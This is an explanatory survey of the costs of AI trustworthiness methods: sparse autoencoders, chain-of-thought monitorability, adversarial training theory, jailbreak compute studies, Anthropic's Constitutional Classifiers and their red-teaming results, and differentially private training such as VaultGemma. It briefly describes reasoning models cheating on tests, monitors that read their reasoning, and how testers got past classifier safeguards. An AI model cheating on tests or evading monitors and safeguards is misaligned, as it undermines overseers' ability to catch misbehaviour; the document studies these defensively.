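Sparse autoencoders need separate training runs. For *Gemma Scope* (2024), Google DeepMind trained hundreds of them on its Gemma 2 models, using about 15% of the computing used to train the 9-billion-parameter version. It also stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. These are large requirements, but a developer has to meet them only once per model, however many people use it afterwards.

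An autoencoder's features can leave out a substantial part of what the model uses. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), OpenAI researchers trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on the activations of GPT-4. When they ran GPT-4 on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the real activations, it performed like a model trained with about a tenth as much computing. The features may also not be unique. According to work cited in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, autoencoders that start from different random numbers find different features, and on some tests partly random autoencoders do as well as fully trained ones.

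A list of features also doesn't explain how the model gets from one to the next. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI recount that an early attempt to build circuits from features needed thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain a behaviour. Circuit tracing, which Anthropic published in 2025, gives cleaner results. It replaces parts of the model with a more readable substitute and graphs how features influence one another as the model produces an answer. But it does not fully explain why attention heads attend to particular tokens. The connections between features are also too noisy to interpret across prompts, so researchers have to draw a new graph for each one.

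That makes staff the main expense. Anthropic said in 2025 that people needed a few hours to understand a graph, even for a prompt of a few dozen words, and that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it had tried. At two hours each, 1,000 prompts would occupy one person for about a year. That is affordable for investigating a few suspicious answers but far too expensive for checking everything a chatbot writes. Linear probes are cheap enough to run on every query, but they only detect whether a property is present.

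### Readable reasoning

Models that reason in text before they answer offer another route to interpretability, because anyone can read the text without new tools. Experiments reviewed by Barez and colleagues show that this text is often not a faithful explanation of the answer. It may still be good enough for a monitor, usually another language model, to check for a particular kind of misbehaviour, such as cheating on a test. Monitorability is the degree to which this works, and a model can be quite monitorable without its reasoning revealing every cause of its answers.

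In *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), OpenAI compared several leading models and found most of them fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Monitors that could read the reasoning caught more than monitors that saw only the models' actions, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A developer can therefore choose between a large model that reasons briefly and an equally capable smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller one is easier to monitor but needs more computing per answer, and OpenAI calls this extra computing a monitorability tax.

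The extra cost applies to every query, so it matters far more to a global chatbot company than to a single hospital. The developer can keep the model equally capable just by spending more money, which is a much better trade-off than weight sparsity offers.

This trade-off depends on models continuing to reason in a way that monitors can follow. The December 2025 study found that reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind these models, had not materially reduced monitorability at the scale used at the time. But in September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become less monitorable. A concept layer stays in place because the developer built it into the network, but nothing comparable keeps reasoning readable, so a developer who can make this trade-off with one model may not be able to make it with the next.

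## What robustness costs in accuracy, data and computing

A developer who wants a model to withstand altered inputs may have to accept lower accuracy, collect more data and pay for more computing. Researchers have proved that each of these drawbacks is unavoidable on certain kinds of data, but they disagree about how closely real data resemble those kinds.

### The computing behind adversarial training

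Adversarial training is a min-max problem, because it minimises the loss on the most damaging version of each image. Developers approximate the search for that version with projected gradient descent, which starts from a small random change $\delta_0$ and repeats the step

$$\delta_{t+1} = \text{clip}_r\big(\delta_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_\delta\,\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta_t),\, y))\big)$$

The gradient shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss. Every pixel moves by $\alpha$ in that direction, and clipping keeps its total change within the budget $r$.

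Each attack step runs the image forward through the network and a gradient back through it, which takes nearly as much computation as an ordinary training step. Developers commonly take ten attack steps, so the network runs eleven times for each update of its parameters instead of once. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts the computation for such an update at nine times the ordinary amount. The attack steps can skip calculating the gradient for the parameters, which probably explains why the figure is below eleven.

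Developers can't run the attack steps in parallel, because each one starts from the change the last one produced. Timings in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) imply that an ordinary pass through the training data took about 5.5 seconds in its set-up, and that each attack step added about 2.6 seconds. A pass with 40 steps would therefore take about 110 seconds. The paper's method replaces the sequence with a single, larger computation and took 12.7 seconds, but it saves no time for developers who would have used only one or two steps.

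Training with one-step attacks can fail, as Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) explain in *SORA*. If every training attack moves the pixels by the same amount, the network can learn to be right at exactly that distance and wrong at shorter ones. Its accuracy against multi-step attacks then drops to nearly 0%, often within one pass through the data. Its accuracy against the one-step attack rises, sometimes above its accuracy on unaltered images, so a developer who tested only with the training attack would think the model was excellent. SORA varies the step size according to how sharply the loss curves, using gradients that training computes anyway. It prevented the collapse in all the paper's experiments. Robust training still takes extra computing, but better methods are reducing the amount.

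### A theorem about accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that making a model robust can unavoidably reduce its accuracy. Their proof uses a simple data distribution, illustrated here with a medical example. The correct diagnosis $y$ is +1 (pneumonia) or −1 (healthy) with equal probability. The scan has one strong feature, which equals $y$ with probability $q = 0.95$ and $-y$ otherwise, and $d$ weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1.

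With 10,000 weak features and $\eta = 0.03$, a single weak feature gives the right diagnosis about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. A developer who cares only about ordinary accuracy should ignore the strong feature and use the average.

Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to $2\eta = 0.06$. This hardly affects the strong feature, which is either +1 or −1, but it can move the average from 0.03 to −0.03. The classifier's accuracy then falls from 99.9% to 0.1%.

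The theorem covers every possible classifier on this distribution. If a classifier makes errors on a share $e$ of unaltered cases, then

$$\text{accuracy under attack} \;\le\; \frac{q}{1-q}\,e$$

With $q = 0.95$ the fraction equals 19, so a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack.

The strong feature is misleading in 5% of cases. A classifier that errs in only 1% of all cases can get at most a fifth of these misleading cases wrong, so when the strong and weak features conflict, it must follow the weak ones at least four times in five. The attacker takes an ordinary case, in which both agree, and shifts the weak features until they indicate the opposite diagnosis. The altered case looks exactly like a natural conflict with that opposite diagnosis, so the classifier again follows the weak features at least four times in five, which is now the wrong choice.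 Ordinary cases make up 95% of the data, so accuracy under attack is at most 0.95 × 1/5 = 19%. The classifier could gain some accuracy on the other 5% by contradicting both kinds of feature at once, but that would cause more errors elsewhere than it prevented.

| Accuracy on unaltered cases | Highest possible accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 97% | 57% |
| 98% | 38% |
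| 99% | 19% |

A classifier that uses only the strong feature achieves the results in the top row. So on this distribution, a developer can get robustness by giving up about five points of accuracy, and no amount of data or computing will reduce that loss.

The result assumes that the strong feature is imperfect, since a classifier that used a perfect one would be both accurate and robust. It also assumes that the attacker's budget is at least $2\eta$, enough to reverse the weak features completely.

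Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in real images. With few training examples, adversarial training sometimes improved ordinary accuracy because it stopped the network from relying on accidental details. With the full datasets, it reduced ordinary accuracy, and stronger attacks during training reduced it further. They concluded that ordinary networks get some of their accuracy from brittle features that robust networks cannot use, and that robust networks rely more on features people can recognise.

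### Whether real images fit the theorem

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied that standard image collections are very different from this distribution. They measured the distance from each training image to the nearest training image of a different class, where distance is the largest difference in any one pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Usual attack budget | Smallest distance between classes |
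|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images. In every row the distance is more than twice the budget, so an attacker who starts from a picture of a cat can't get halfway to any picture of a dog in the collection.

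Yang and colleagues then proved that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever classes are this far apart. The classifier measures the distance from an image to the closest member of each class and picks the nearest class. For an unaltered cat, the distance to the class "cat" is zero and the distance to every other class is at least 0.212. After a change of 0.031, the distance to "cat" is at most 0.031 and the distance to every other class is at least 0.181, so the answer is still "cat". The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues doesn't apply here because it assumes that the classes follow overlapping normal distributions and that the allowed change is large enough to move the weak features from one class's average to the other's.

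This proof shows only that such a classifier exists, not how to train it. The classifier needs the distance to every possible cat, including cats nobody has photographed. Trained networks perform far worse. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues found that ordinary training gave 93.8% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% under attack, while adversarial training gave 83.5% and 43.5%. Their most robust model combined a variant of adversarial training with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and reached 84.7% and 52.3%.

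Small changes in pixels can also change what an image shows. When Bartoldson and colleagues attacked their best CIFAR-10 model within the usual limit on pixel changes, they estimated from a small study that people no longer agreed with the original label for about 10% of the altered images. A classifier that labelled these images as people do would score only about 90%, because the test still counts the original labels as correct.

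The reply is less reassuring for the hospital than for the makers of image benchmarks. Cats and dogs are distinct, but pneumonia begins as a faint shadow, and some early cases may differ from healthy scans by less than an attacker is allowed to change. Yang and colleagues warn that curated benchmarks may give a false sense of security. For the standard benchmarks, though, no theorem forces the loss of accuracy that developers see, and newer methods keep reducing it. *Generalist++* (2025) raised the ordinary accuracy of a robust network on ImageNet from 64.0% to 65.5% and made it slightly more robust as well. In *TASER* (2026), a penalty that encourages smooth outputs added 6.3 points of robustness on average to five kinds of adversarial training. Ordinary accuracy fell by 0.5 points, which is within the margin of error. Both gains are modest, and the second comes from training without the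 cropped and shifted images that are usually added to the dataset.

### More data

The CIFAR-10 networks fail under attack mostly on new images. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), an adversarially trained network withstood attacks on about 97% of its training images but only 47% of its test images, even though its ordinary test accuracy was 87%. A network can therefore overfit in its robustness while its ordinary accuracy stays high. Membership inference can also exploit such a large difference between training and test records.

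Schmidt and colleagues showed that part of this gap comes from a shortage of data. They studied two classes whose examples scatter around opposite points in $d$ dimensions, with the noise set so that a single training example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% error. For the same error rate under attack with budget $r$, the number of examples $n$ must satisfy

$$c_1\,\frac{r^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d} \;\le\; n \;\le\; c_2\, r^2\sqrt{d}$$

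where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. The lower limit holds for every learning algorithm. For a fixed budget, the extra data grow roughly with the square root of the dimension. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, whose square root is about 55, and a scan with a million pixels would give 1,000. These figures show only how the requirement grows, because the constants matter and real images are not simple clouds of points.

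Robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning when every pixel is either black or white, because the developer can round each altered pixel back to the nearer of the two before classifying the image. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that this is why researchers made such quick progress on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or nearly white.

The extra examples don't all need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) proved that in the same two-class model, one labelled example and enough unlabelled ones suffice. This could save the hospital most of the cost of paying radiologists to label scans, though it would still need the scans themselves.

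Developers can also train on synthetic images. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images, compared with 60,000 in the original collection, and reached 74% accuracy under attack, three percentage points above the previous record. The training took more than $10^{21}$ operations. They predicted from a series of smaller runs that accuracy would level off near 90%, and that matching people would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. The forecast assumes the methods of that time, so it is a reason to develop better ones and doesn't prove that the goal is out of reach.

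### More parameters

A robust model may also have to be bigger, which raises the cost of every query. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant $K$, the largest ratio between a change in a model's output and the change in the input that caused it. A smooth model has a small $K$, so a small change to an image can't do much. If a model with $p$ parameters fits $n$ noisy training examples in $d$ dimensions very closely, then, leaving out constants and logarithms,

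$$K \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Suppose the hospital has 10,000 scans that vary in 1,000 independent ways. About 10,000 parameters are enough to fit them, but $K$ would be at least about 32, so a change of 0.01 in some inputs could move the output by 0.32. To bring $K$ down to 1, the hospital needs $n \times d$, or 10 million, parameters.

The proof uses a counting argument. In high dimensions, a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. The chance that one such function, chosen in advance, matches $n$ noisy labels is at most about $e^{-nd/K^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if $p$ is at least about $nd/K^2$.

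Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with earlier experiments on MNIST, and called the comparison highly speculative. If the 60,000 digit images vary along 15 to 150 dimensions, then by the law a robust network needs about 1 to 10 million parameters. In the experiments, accuracy under attack jumped from 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a robust network would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, about a hundred times as many as the robust networks of 2021 had.

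The law applies only to models that fit the training labels more closely than the noise in those labels justifies, so a developer may be able to avoid it by stopping training earlier. It also assumes isoperimetry, the property that makes smooth functions nearly constant in high dimensions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) argues that for data in general, about $n$ parameters may be enough for $n$ training examples. Without the assumption, the remaining limit is very weak. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) gives it as $K$ of order $n^{1/d}$, which for 60,000 examples is about 2 in 15 dimensions and practically 1 in 784. A large model isn't automatically robust, since the law gives only a necessary condition.

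### What a certificate costs per prediction

Adversarial training adds nothing to the cost of a query, but it gives no guarantee. Randomised smoothing does, and the user pays for it with every prediction. The hospital adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel of a scan, runs the network on many noisy copies and reports the most common diagnosis. Let $p_A$ be the share of all possible noisy copies that would produce this diagnosis. If $p_A$ is above one half, no change to the scan with a total length below

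$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can alter the result. Here the length is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that 0.933 becomes 1.5.

The extra computation goes into estimating $p_A$. Even if the diagnosis is the same for all $N$ copies, the hospital can claim with 99.9% confidence only that $p_A \ge 0.001^{1/N}$.

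| Noisy copies, all in agreement | $p_A$ is at least | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.5σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.8σ |

Using 10,000 copies instead of 100 takes 100 times as much computing and roughly doubles the radius. If one run of the network costs a hundredth of a penny, a certificate based on 10,000 copies costs £1 per scan. A hospital might pay that for a difficult case, but a company could not pay it for each of billions of queries. The copies can run in parallel, so the patient need not wait longer.

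The hospital could enlarge the radius with less computing by adding more noise, but the network would then have to diagnose noisier scans and would make more mistakes. The guarantee is also weaker than the radius suggests. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and 10,000 copies, $R$ is 0.8. On a scan with 10,000 pixels, an attacker reaches that limit by shifting every pixel by 0.008, less than 1% of the range from black to white.

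### Size, training and reasoning in language models

Pixel budgets don't carry over to language models, because attackers can write any text they like. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give answers its developer trained it to refuse. Researchers usually report how often an attack succeeds within a fixed number of attempts. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) argue that this hides how much computing an attacker needs, so they measured the computing required for an attack to succeed on half of the harmful requests in a test set. They tested three automated attacks: one requires access to the model's weights, one uses another language model to rewrite the request, and one tries ready-made templates. The table gives the results in trillions of operations, and "never" means that the attack did not reach 50% success within ten attempts.

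| Model | Attack using the weights | Rewriting attack | Template attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 400 | 39 | 23 |
| Tulu 3, before instruction training | 59 | 11 | 9 |
| Tulu 3, after training on example answers | never | never | 52 |
| Tulu 3, after training on preferences | 521 | 80 | 41 |
| Tulu 3, after reinforcement learning | 504 | 72 | 26 |
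| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | never | 31 | 21 |
| Qwen3, same size, with safety training | 189 | 45 | 25 |

Breaking the larger Qwen2.5 model with the weight-based attack takes 20 times as much computing as breaking the smaller one. Most of the increase comes from the model's size. It has 14 times as many parameters, so every run takes about 14 times as much computing, for honest users as well as attackers. The attacker needs only about 1.4 times as many attempts. Template attacks still succeeded against the larger model on 94% of the harmful requests within ten attempts.

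The Tulu 3 model was most robust after it had learned from example answers. The later training stages, which improve other abilities, made every attack easier. Safety training for Qwen3 made two attacks harder and the third easier. Ehghaghi and colleagues summarise this as an increase in the total effort attacks require, but a developer has to worry about the attack that became easier. All of these models have at most 8 billion parameters, and the pattern may not hold for today's leading systems, which are thought to have far more.

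Developers can also make models more robust by having them reason for longer. OpenAI reported in January 2025, in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, that longer reasoning helped its o1-preview and o1-mini models resist many attacks, with important exceptions, although nobody had trained them against those attacks. Both models are now well out of date. Another method is to have several models vote on an answer. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations*, tested attacks on a small language model that graded other models' answers. A committee of seven different models cut the attacks' success rate from 73.8% to 19.3%, but it needs roughly seven times the computing if the models are of similar size.

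### Spending only on suspicious conversations

Longer reasoning and committees increase the computing needed for every query, although nearly all queries are harmless. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers use most of their computing on the few queries that look suspicious. These separate models check conversations with Claude, Anthropic's language model, and block those in which users seek dangerous help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a written set of rules, the "constitution". The version published in 2025 increased the computing needed to run Claude by 23% and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic.

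In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe how they reduced the computing their system needs in stages, although the first change increased it by 50%. They replaced the previous generation's separate checks on questions and answers with an "exchange classifier" that reads each answer together with its question. Paid testers then found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt.

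Next they put a smaller classifier in front. It reads everything and passes on about 10% of conversations to the larger one, which makes the final decision. The small classifier can afford to be over-suspicious, because a false alarm at this point costs only a second look. Suppose the large classifier costs 1 unit per conversation and the small one a third of that. The average cost is then

$$\frac{1}{3} + 0.10 \times 1 \approx 0.433$$

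and the small classifier accounts for $0.333 / 0.433$, or 77%, of it. The cheap stage dominates the bill because it handles ten times as many conversations. Even a free second stage would save only 23%, so any further large saving had to come from the first.

A linear probe lets the first stage run with almost no extra computing, because it reads activations that Claude has already computed while writing its answer. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues based on Google's Gemma models, a probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many.

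Training such a probe is awkward because the probe must score every token, but each label covers a whole conversation. A conversation labelled harmful may begin with innocent sentences. The training averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't trigger an alarm, and gives the most weight to the places that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful. Removing either measure let more attacks through.

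In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of conversations to the large classifier, and the decision combines both scores. This works better than combining two separate classifiers because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. The probe itself uses almost no computing, so the average per conversation is about 0.055 units, an eighth of 0.433.

| System | Computing (previous generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
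|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small and large classifier | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe and large classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold reduction in computing, but they compare against their own exchange classifier, which uses the most computing of any system in the table. Compared with the previous generation, the reduction is about 29-fold, which is still large. Part of it comes from newer underlying models and faster software, which by themselves cut the large classifier's computing to a third.

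In a like-for-like comparison, the final system refused about a third fewer queries than the previous generation, 0.05% against 0.073% when the researchers ran the older system themselves. The larger fall, from 0.38% to 0.05%, or from 3,800 to 500 refusals per million queries, compares the final system with the one published in 2025. The two-classifier system refused even less than the final one.

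Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. After 30 hours, one tester found an attack that drew out answers to more than five of the eight forbidden test questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Nobody found an attack that did this for all eight. Paid testers had also failed to find one against the earlier two-classifier system, but outside experts later succeeded, with considerable effort and automated tools.

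One serious weakness in 198,000 attempts is weak evidence of how often such weaknesses occur. If the final system were no more robust than the previous generation, that many attempts would produce about 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, and the chance of finding one or none would still be about 12%. The results therefore support the claim that the final system is at least as robust while using far less computing. They give weaker support to the claim that it is more robust. They also cover only weapons questions, and the same protection against fraud or hacking would require new rules, new training examples and probably some more refusals.

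## What it costs to keep training data private

Differential privacy limits how much a model can depend on any one training record. This matters little for a model learning to recognize common diseases from scans, because no single patient's scan is essential, but the model will do worse on a rare disease if the training data contains only one example. Private training also takes far more data and computation than ordinary training.

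### Why rare cases may require memorisation

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proved that under certain conditions no model can get close to the best possible accuracy without memorising some labels. Suppose the hospital's scans come from thousands of groups of patients, such as "tuberculosis in a patient with one lung". The proof has four premises:

1. A few groups are common and most are rare, but the rare ones together make up a substantial share of cases.
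2. The learner does not know in advance how common each group is.
3. The learner can't reliably predict a group's label until it has seen an example from that group.
4. Learning the label of one example improves predictions for the rest of its group.

Now suppose that only one of 100,000 scans comes from a particular group. The group may account for one in 100,000 future patients, in which case its label is worth learning. It may also be a freak case that occurs once in ten million. One scan is not enough to tell these apart, so the best strategy is to memorise the label either way. A model that doesn't do so pays a price:

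$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1 \times (\text{expected number of single examples it gets wrong})$$

Here $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of a group that has appeared exactly once in the data. Feldman worked through a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 groups, where the second most common group is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their group, and $\tau_1$ is about 0.47/50,000. A model that learned nothing from these single examples would lose about 0.17 × 0.47, or 8 percentage points of accuracy. With ten possible labels it would guess some of them correctly, which reduces the loss to about 7 points. The lowest possible error is about 15%, so the loss would increase the number of errors by almost half.

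Differential privacy prevents this kind of memorisation when $\varepsilon$ is small. If a model that hadn't trained on Anna's unusual scan would label it correctly 10% of the time, then training on it with $\varepsilon = 1$ can raise that figure to at most about 27%.

Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) proved in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* that for some tasks, an accurate model must store nearly everything about many individual training examples, not just their labels. This includes details irrelevant to the task. Suppose each patient's record is a list of yes-or-no features, and each disease fixes some of them while the rest are random. If the training data includes only one patient with a disease, the learner can't tell which features the disease fixes, so the model has to store them all to recognise the next case. With many such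 patients, the learner can tell which features are random, and a much smaller model is enough.

This proof assumes that knowing one group gives no information about the others, which Brown and colleagues call a significant simplification for language and images. It also concerns the information a model contains, which an attacker may not be able to extract. Simple attacks did, however, recover examples from small networks trained on synthetic data. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for other simplified tasks with a single relevant example. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), experiments on images and text support Feldman's theory, but it is unclear how far such results apply to typical datasets.

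We can conclude even less from the proofs about very large public datasets. Nobody has measured how much of the web consists of single examples in Feldman's sense. A model trained on the web sees many examples of most things and can often infer a rare case from related ones, which weakens the third premise. However, new rare cases keep appearing as a collection grows, so size alone doesn't remove the problem. Much of what such a model memorises is also harmless, like the population of a small town, and the proofs don't distinguish this from a patient's diagnosis.

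### DP-SGD step by step

DP-SGD changes how each training step uses the records:

1. **Sample.** The computer picks a random batch, giving every record the same small chance of inclusion.
2. **Limit.** It calculates a separate gradient for each record and shortens any that is longer than a limit $C$. If $C = 1$, it multiplies a gradient of length 5 by 0.2 and leaves one of length 0.5 alone. This caps the influence of any scan, including a poisoned one.
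3. **Add noise.** It adds up the gradients and adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every number in the sum.
4. **Average.** It divides the result by the batch size $B$ and uses it to update the parameters.
5. **Count.** Every step reveals a little more about the records, so a program called a privacy accountant calculates the total epsilon from $\sigma$, the batch size, the number of records and the number of steps.

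The gradient that reaches the parameters is

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left[\sum_{i \in \text{batch}} \text{clip}_C\big(\nabla_\theta\,\ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)\big) + \sigma C z\right]$$

where $z$ is a list of independent random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

Random sampling protects privacy because a record outside the batch can't affect that training step. But it is hard to do quickly, so most developers shuffle the records and use fixed batches instead. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, point out that many of these developers still report the epsilon for random sampling, although the provable guarantee for shuffling is weaker. A published epsilon can therefore imply more privacy than has been proven.

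Ertan and van Dijk also proved a lower limit on the noise. If one pass through the shuffled data consists of $M$ steps, strong privacy requires

$$\sigma \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\ln M}}$$

The lower limit on $\sigma$ is about 0.27 for 1,000 steps and still 0.19 for a million. With less noise than this in a pass of 1,000 steps, an attacker who sees every update could test for Anna's scan in the data with an error rate of at most about 28%, whether or not it was there, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually see only the finished model, and Ertan and van Dijk attribute the limit to the assumption of such a powerful attacker, not to DP-SGD itself. The theorem also restricts only $\sigma$, and the harm a given $\sigma$ does depends on the batch size.

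### Why private training needs large batches and small models

The noise in each number of the averaged gradient has standard deviation $\sigma C / B$. With $C = 1$ this is the noise-batch ratio. Over a model with $p$ parameters, the noise has a total length of about

$$\frac{\sigma}{B}\sqrt{p}$$

while the averaged gradient can't be longer than 1. Suppose the hospital trains a network with a million parameters and $\sigma = 1$. With batches of 1,000 scans, the noise has length 1, so it is at least as large as the gradient it hides. With batches of 20,000, its length is 0.05 and the network can learn. Each scan then takes part in more steps, so the hospital needs a somewhat larger $\sigma$ to keep the same epsilon, and beyond some point larger batches hardly help.

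Training a language model takes roughly $6pBST$ operations, where $p$ is the number of parameters, $B$ the batch size, $S$ the number of tokens in each example and $T$ the number of steps. A batch 20 times larger therefore takes 20 times the computation per step. In ordinary training, a developer can use small batches and take more steps instead, but in private training those steps would be mostly noise.

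In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models with 4.5 to 778 million parameters at 18 levels of noise to find the best use of a fixed budget. Their batches had at most 1,024 examples, so they predicted the results of larger batches by assuming that, for a given model and number of steps, the loss depends mainly on the ratio of noise to batch size.

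They found that private models should be much smaller than ordinary ones. With $10^{22}$ operations, the best size was about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. Ordinary training uses about 20 tokens per parameter as a rule of thumb, while private training with epsilon between 1 and 10 needed about 1,000 to 100,000. Choosing the model and batch size by these laws took 5 to 100 times less computing than other common choices. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, though less capable.

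Spending more on computing can't by itself restore the capability lost to private training. With data from 100 million people and $\varepsilon = 1$, computing beyond about $10^{20}$ operations brought almost no improvement, and the best model at that point had 114 million parameters. To improve the model further, a developer also needs data from more people or a weaker privacy guarantee. Even a very weak guarantee has a large effect on training. At $\varepsilon = 1000$, which offers no meaningful formal protection against membership inference, the best ratio of tokens to parameters still behaved more as it did at $\varepsilon = 1$ than as in ordinary training.

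McKenna and colleagues suggest that training a billion-parameter model well could take data from a billion people, an epsilon of about 10 and $10^{23}$ operations. More data can reduce this trade-off, but a hospital with 10,000 patients cannot get that much.

### VaultGemma

Google used an improved version of these laws to build VaultGemma 1B, a language model with a billion parameters, which it released in September 2025. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in the technical report *VaultGemma*, give its guarantee as $\varepsilon \le 2$ and $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The batches contained about 518,000 sequences on average, and training took 100,000 steps:

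$$518{,}000 \times 100{,}000 \times 1{,}024 \approx 5.3 \times 10^{13}$$

The model therefore processed about 53 trillion tokens, equivalent to four passes through its 13-trillion-token dataset. By the usual formula, this took about $3.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations. The model was trained on 53,000 tokens per parameter, far more than the rule of thumb of 20, but developers often exceed that ratio for small models to make them cheaper to run.

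With $\sigma \approx 0.61$ and a gradient limit of 1, the noise had a total length of about 0.04. With a batch of 1,000 sequences, the same $\sigma$ would have produced noise about 19 times as long as the longest possible gradient.

The final loss was within 1% of the prediction, which is good evidence for the scaling laws at this size. The benchmark scores, in per cent, show how much performance the model lost through private training.

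| Model | ARC-Easy (school science) | HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | TriviaQA (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B, private | 51.8 | 39.1 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B, not private | 71.3 | 61.0 | 39.8 |
| GPT-2 1.5B, not private, from 2019 | 51.1 | 47.9 | 6.0 |

The loss is largest on TriviaQA, where VaultGemma gets little more than a quarter of Gemma 3's score. This fits Feldman's theory, because each fact needed to answer the questions may appear in few documents. Google describes VaultGemma as comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier, though it is nearly nine points behind GPT-2 on HellaSwag. Privacy explains only part of the gap with Gemma 3, since VaultGemma uses Gemma 2's older data and training recipe.

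To test for memorisation, Google took about a million passages from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens of each and checked whether it produced the next 50. The model never did, even when the test allowed small differences. Every ordinary Gemma model reproduced some passages. The test detects only near-verbatim copying, so the mathematical guarantee is the stronger reason to trust the model.

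VaultGemma still appears to be the largest published language model trained privately from scratch. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's software for private training, mentions private fine-tuning of models with several billion parameters, but VaultGemma is the only privately pretrained model it names.

### Facts that appear more than once

VaultGemma's privacy guarantee protects individual training sequences rather than people. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in their post *VaultGemma* that the model essentially doesn't know a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally provide a fact that occurs in many. If Anna's diagnosis appears on forty web pages, training treats it like any other repeated fact, such as the capital of France.

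The privacy guarantee also treats exact copies of a sequence as separate. Some documents appear up to seven times in the training data, and by the group privacy formula, a sequence with seven copies has an epsilon of 14, compared with 2 for a single copy. The factor $e^{14}$ is about 1.2 million, so the guarantee is practically void for that sequence. Protection is also weaker for a long document, because it is split across several sequences.

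Sinha and McKenna recommend a privacy guarantee for each user when the developer knows which data belong to which user. A hospital knows this about its records, but nobody knows it for the web. Even a guarantee for each user would not cover what other people write about Anna.

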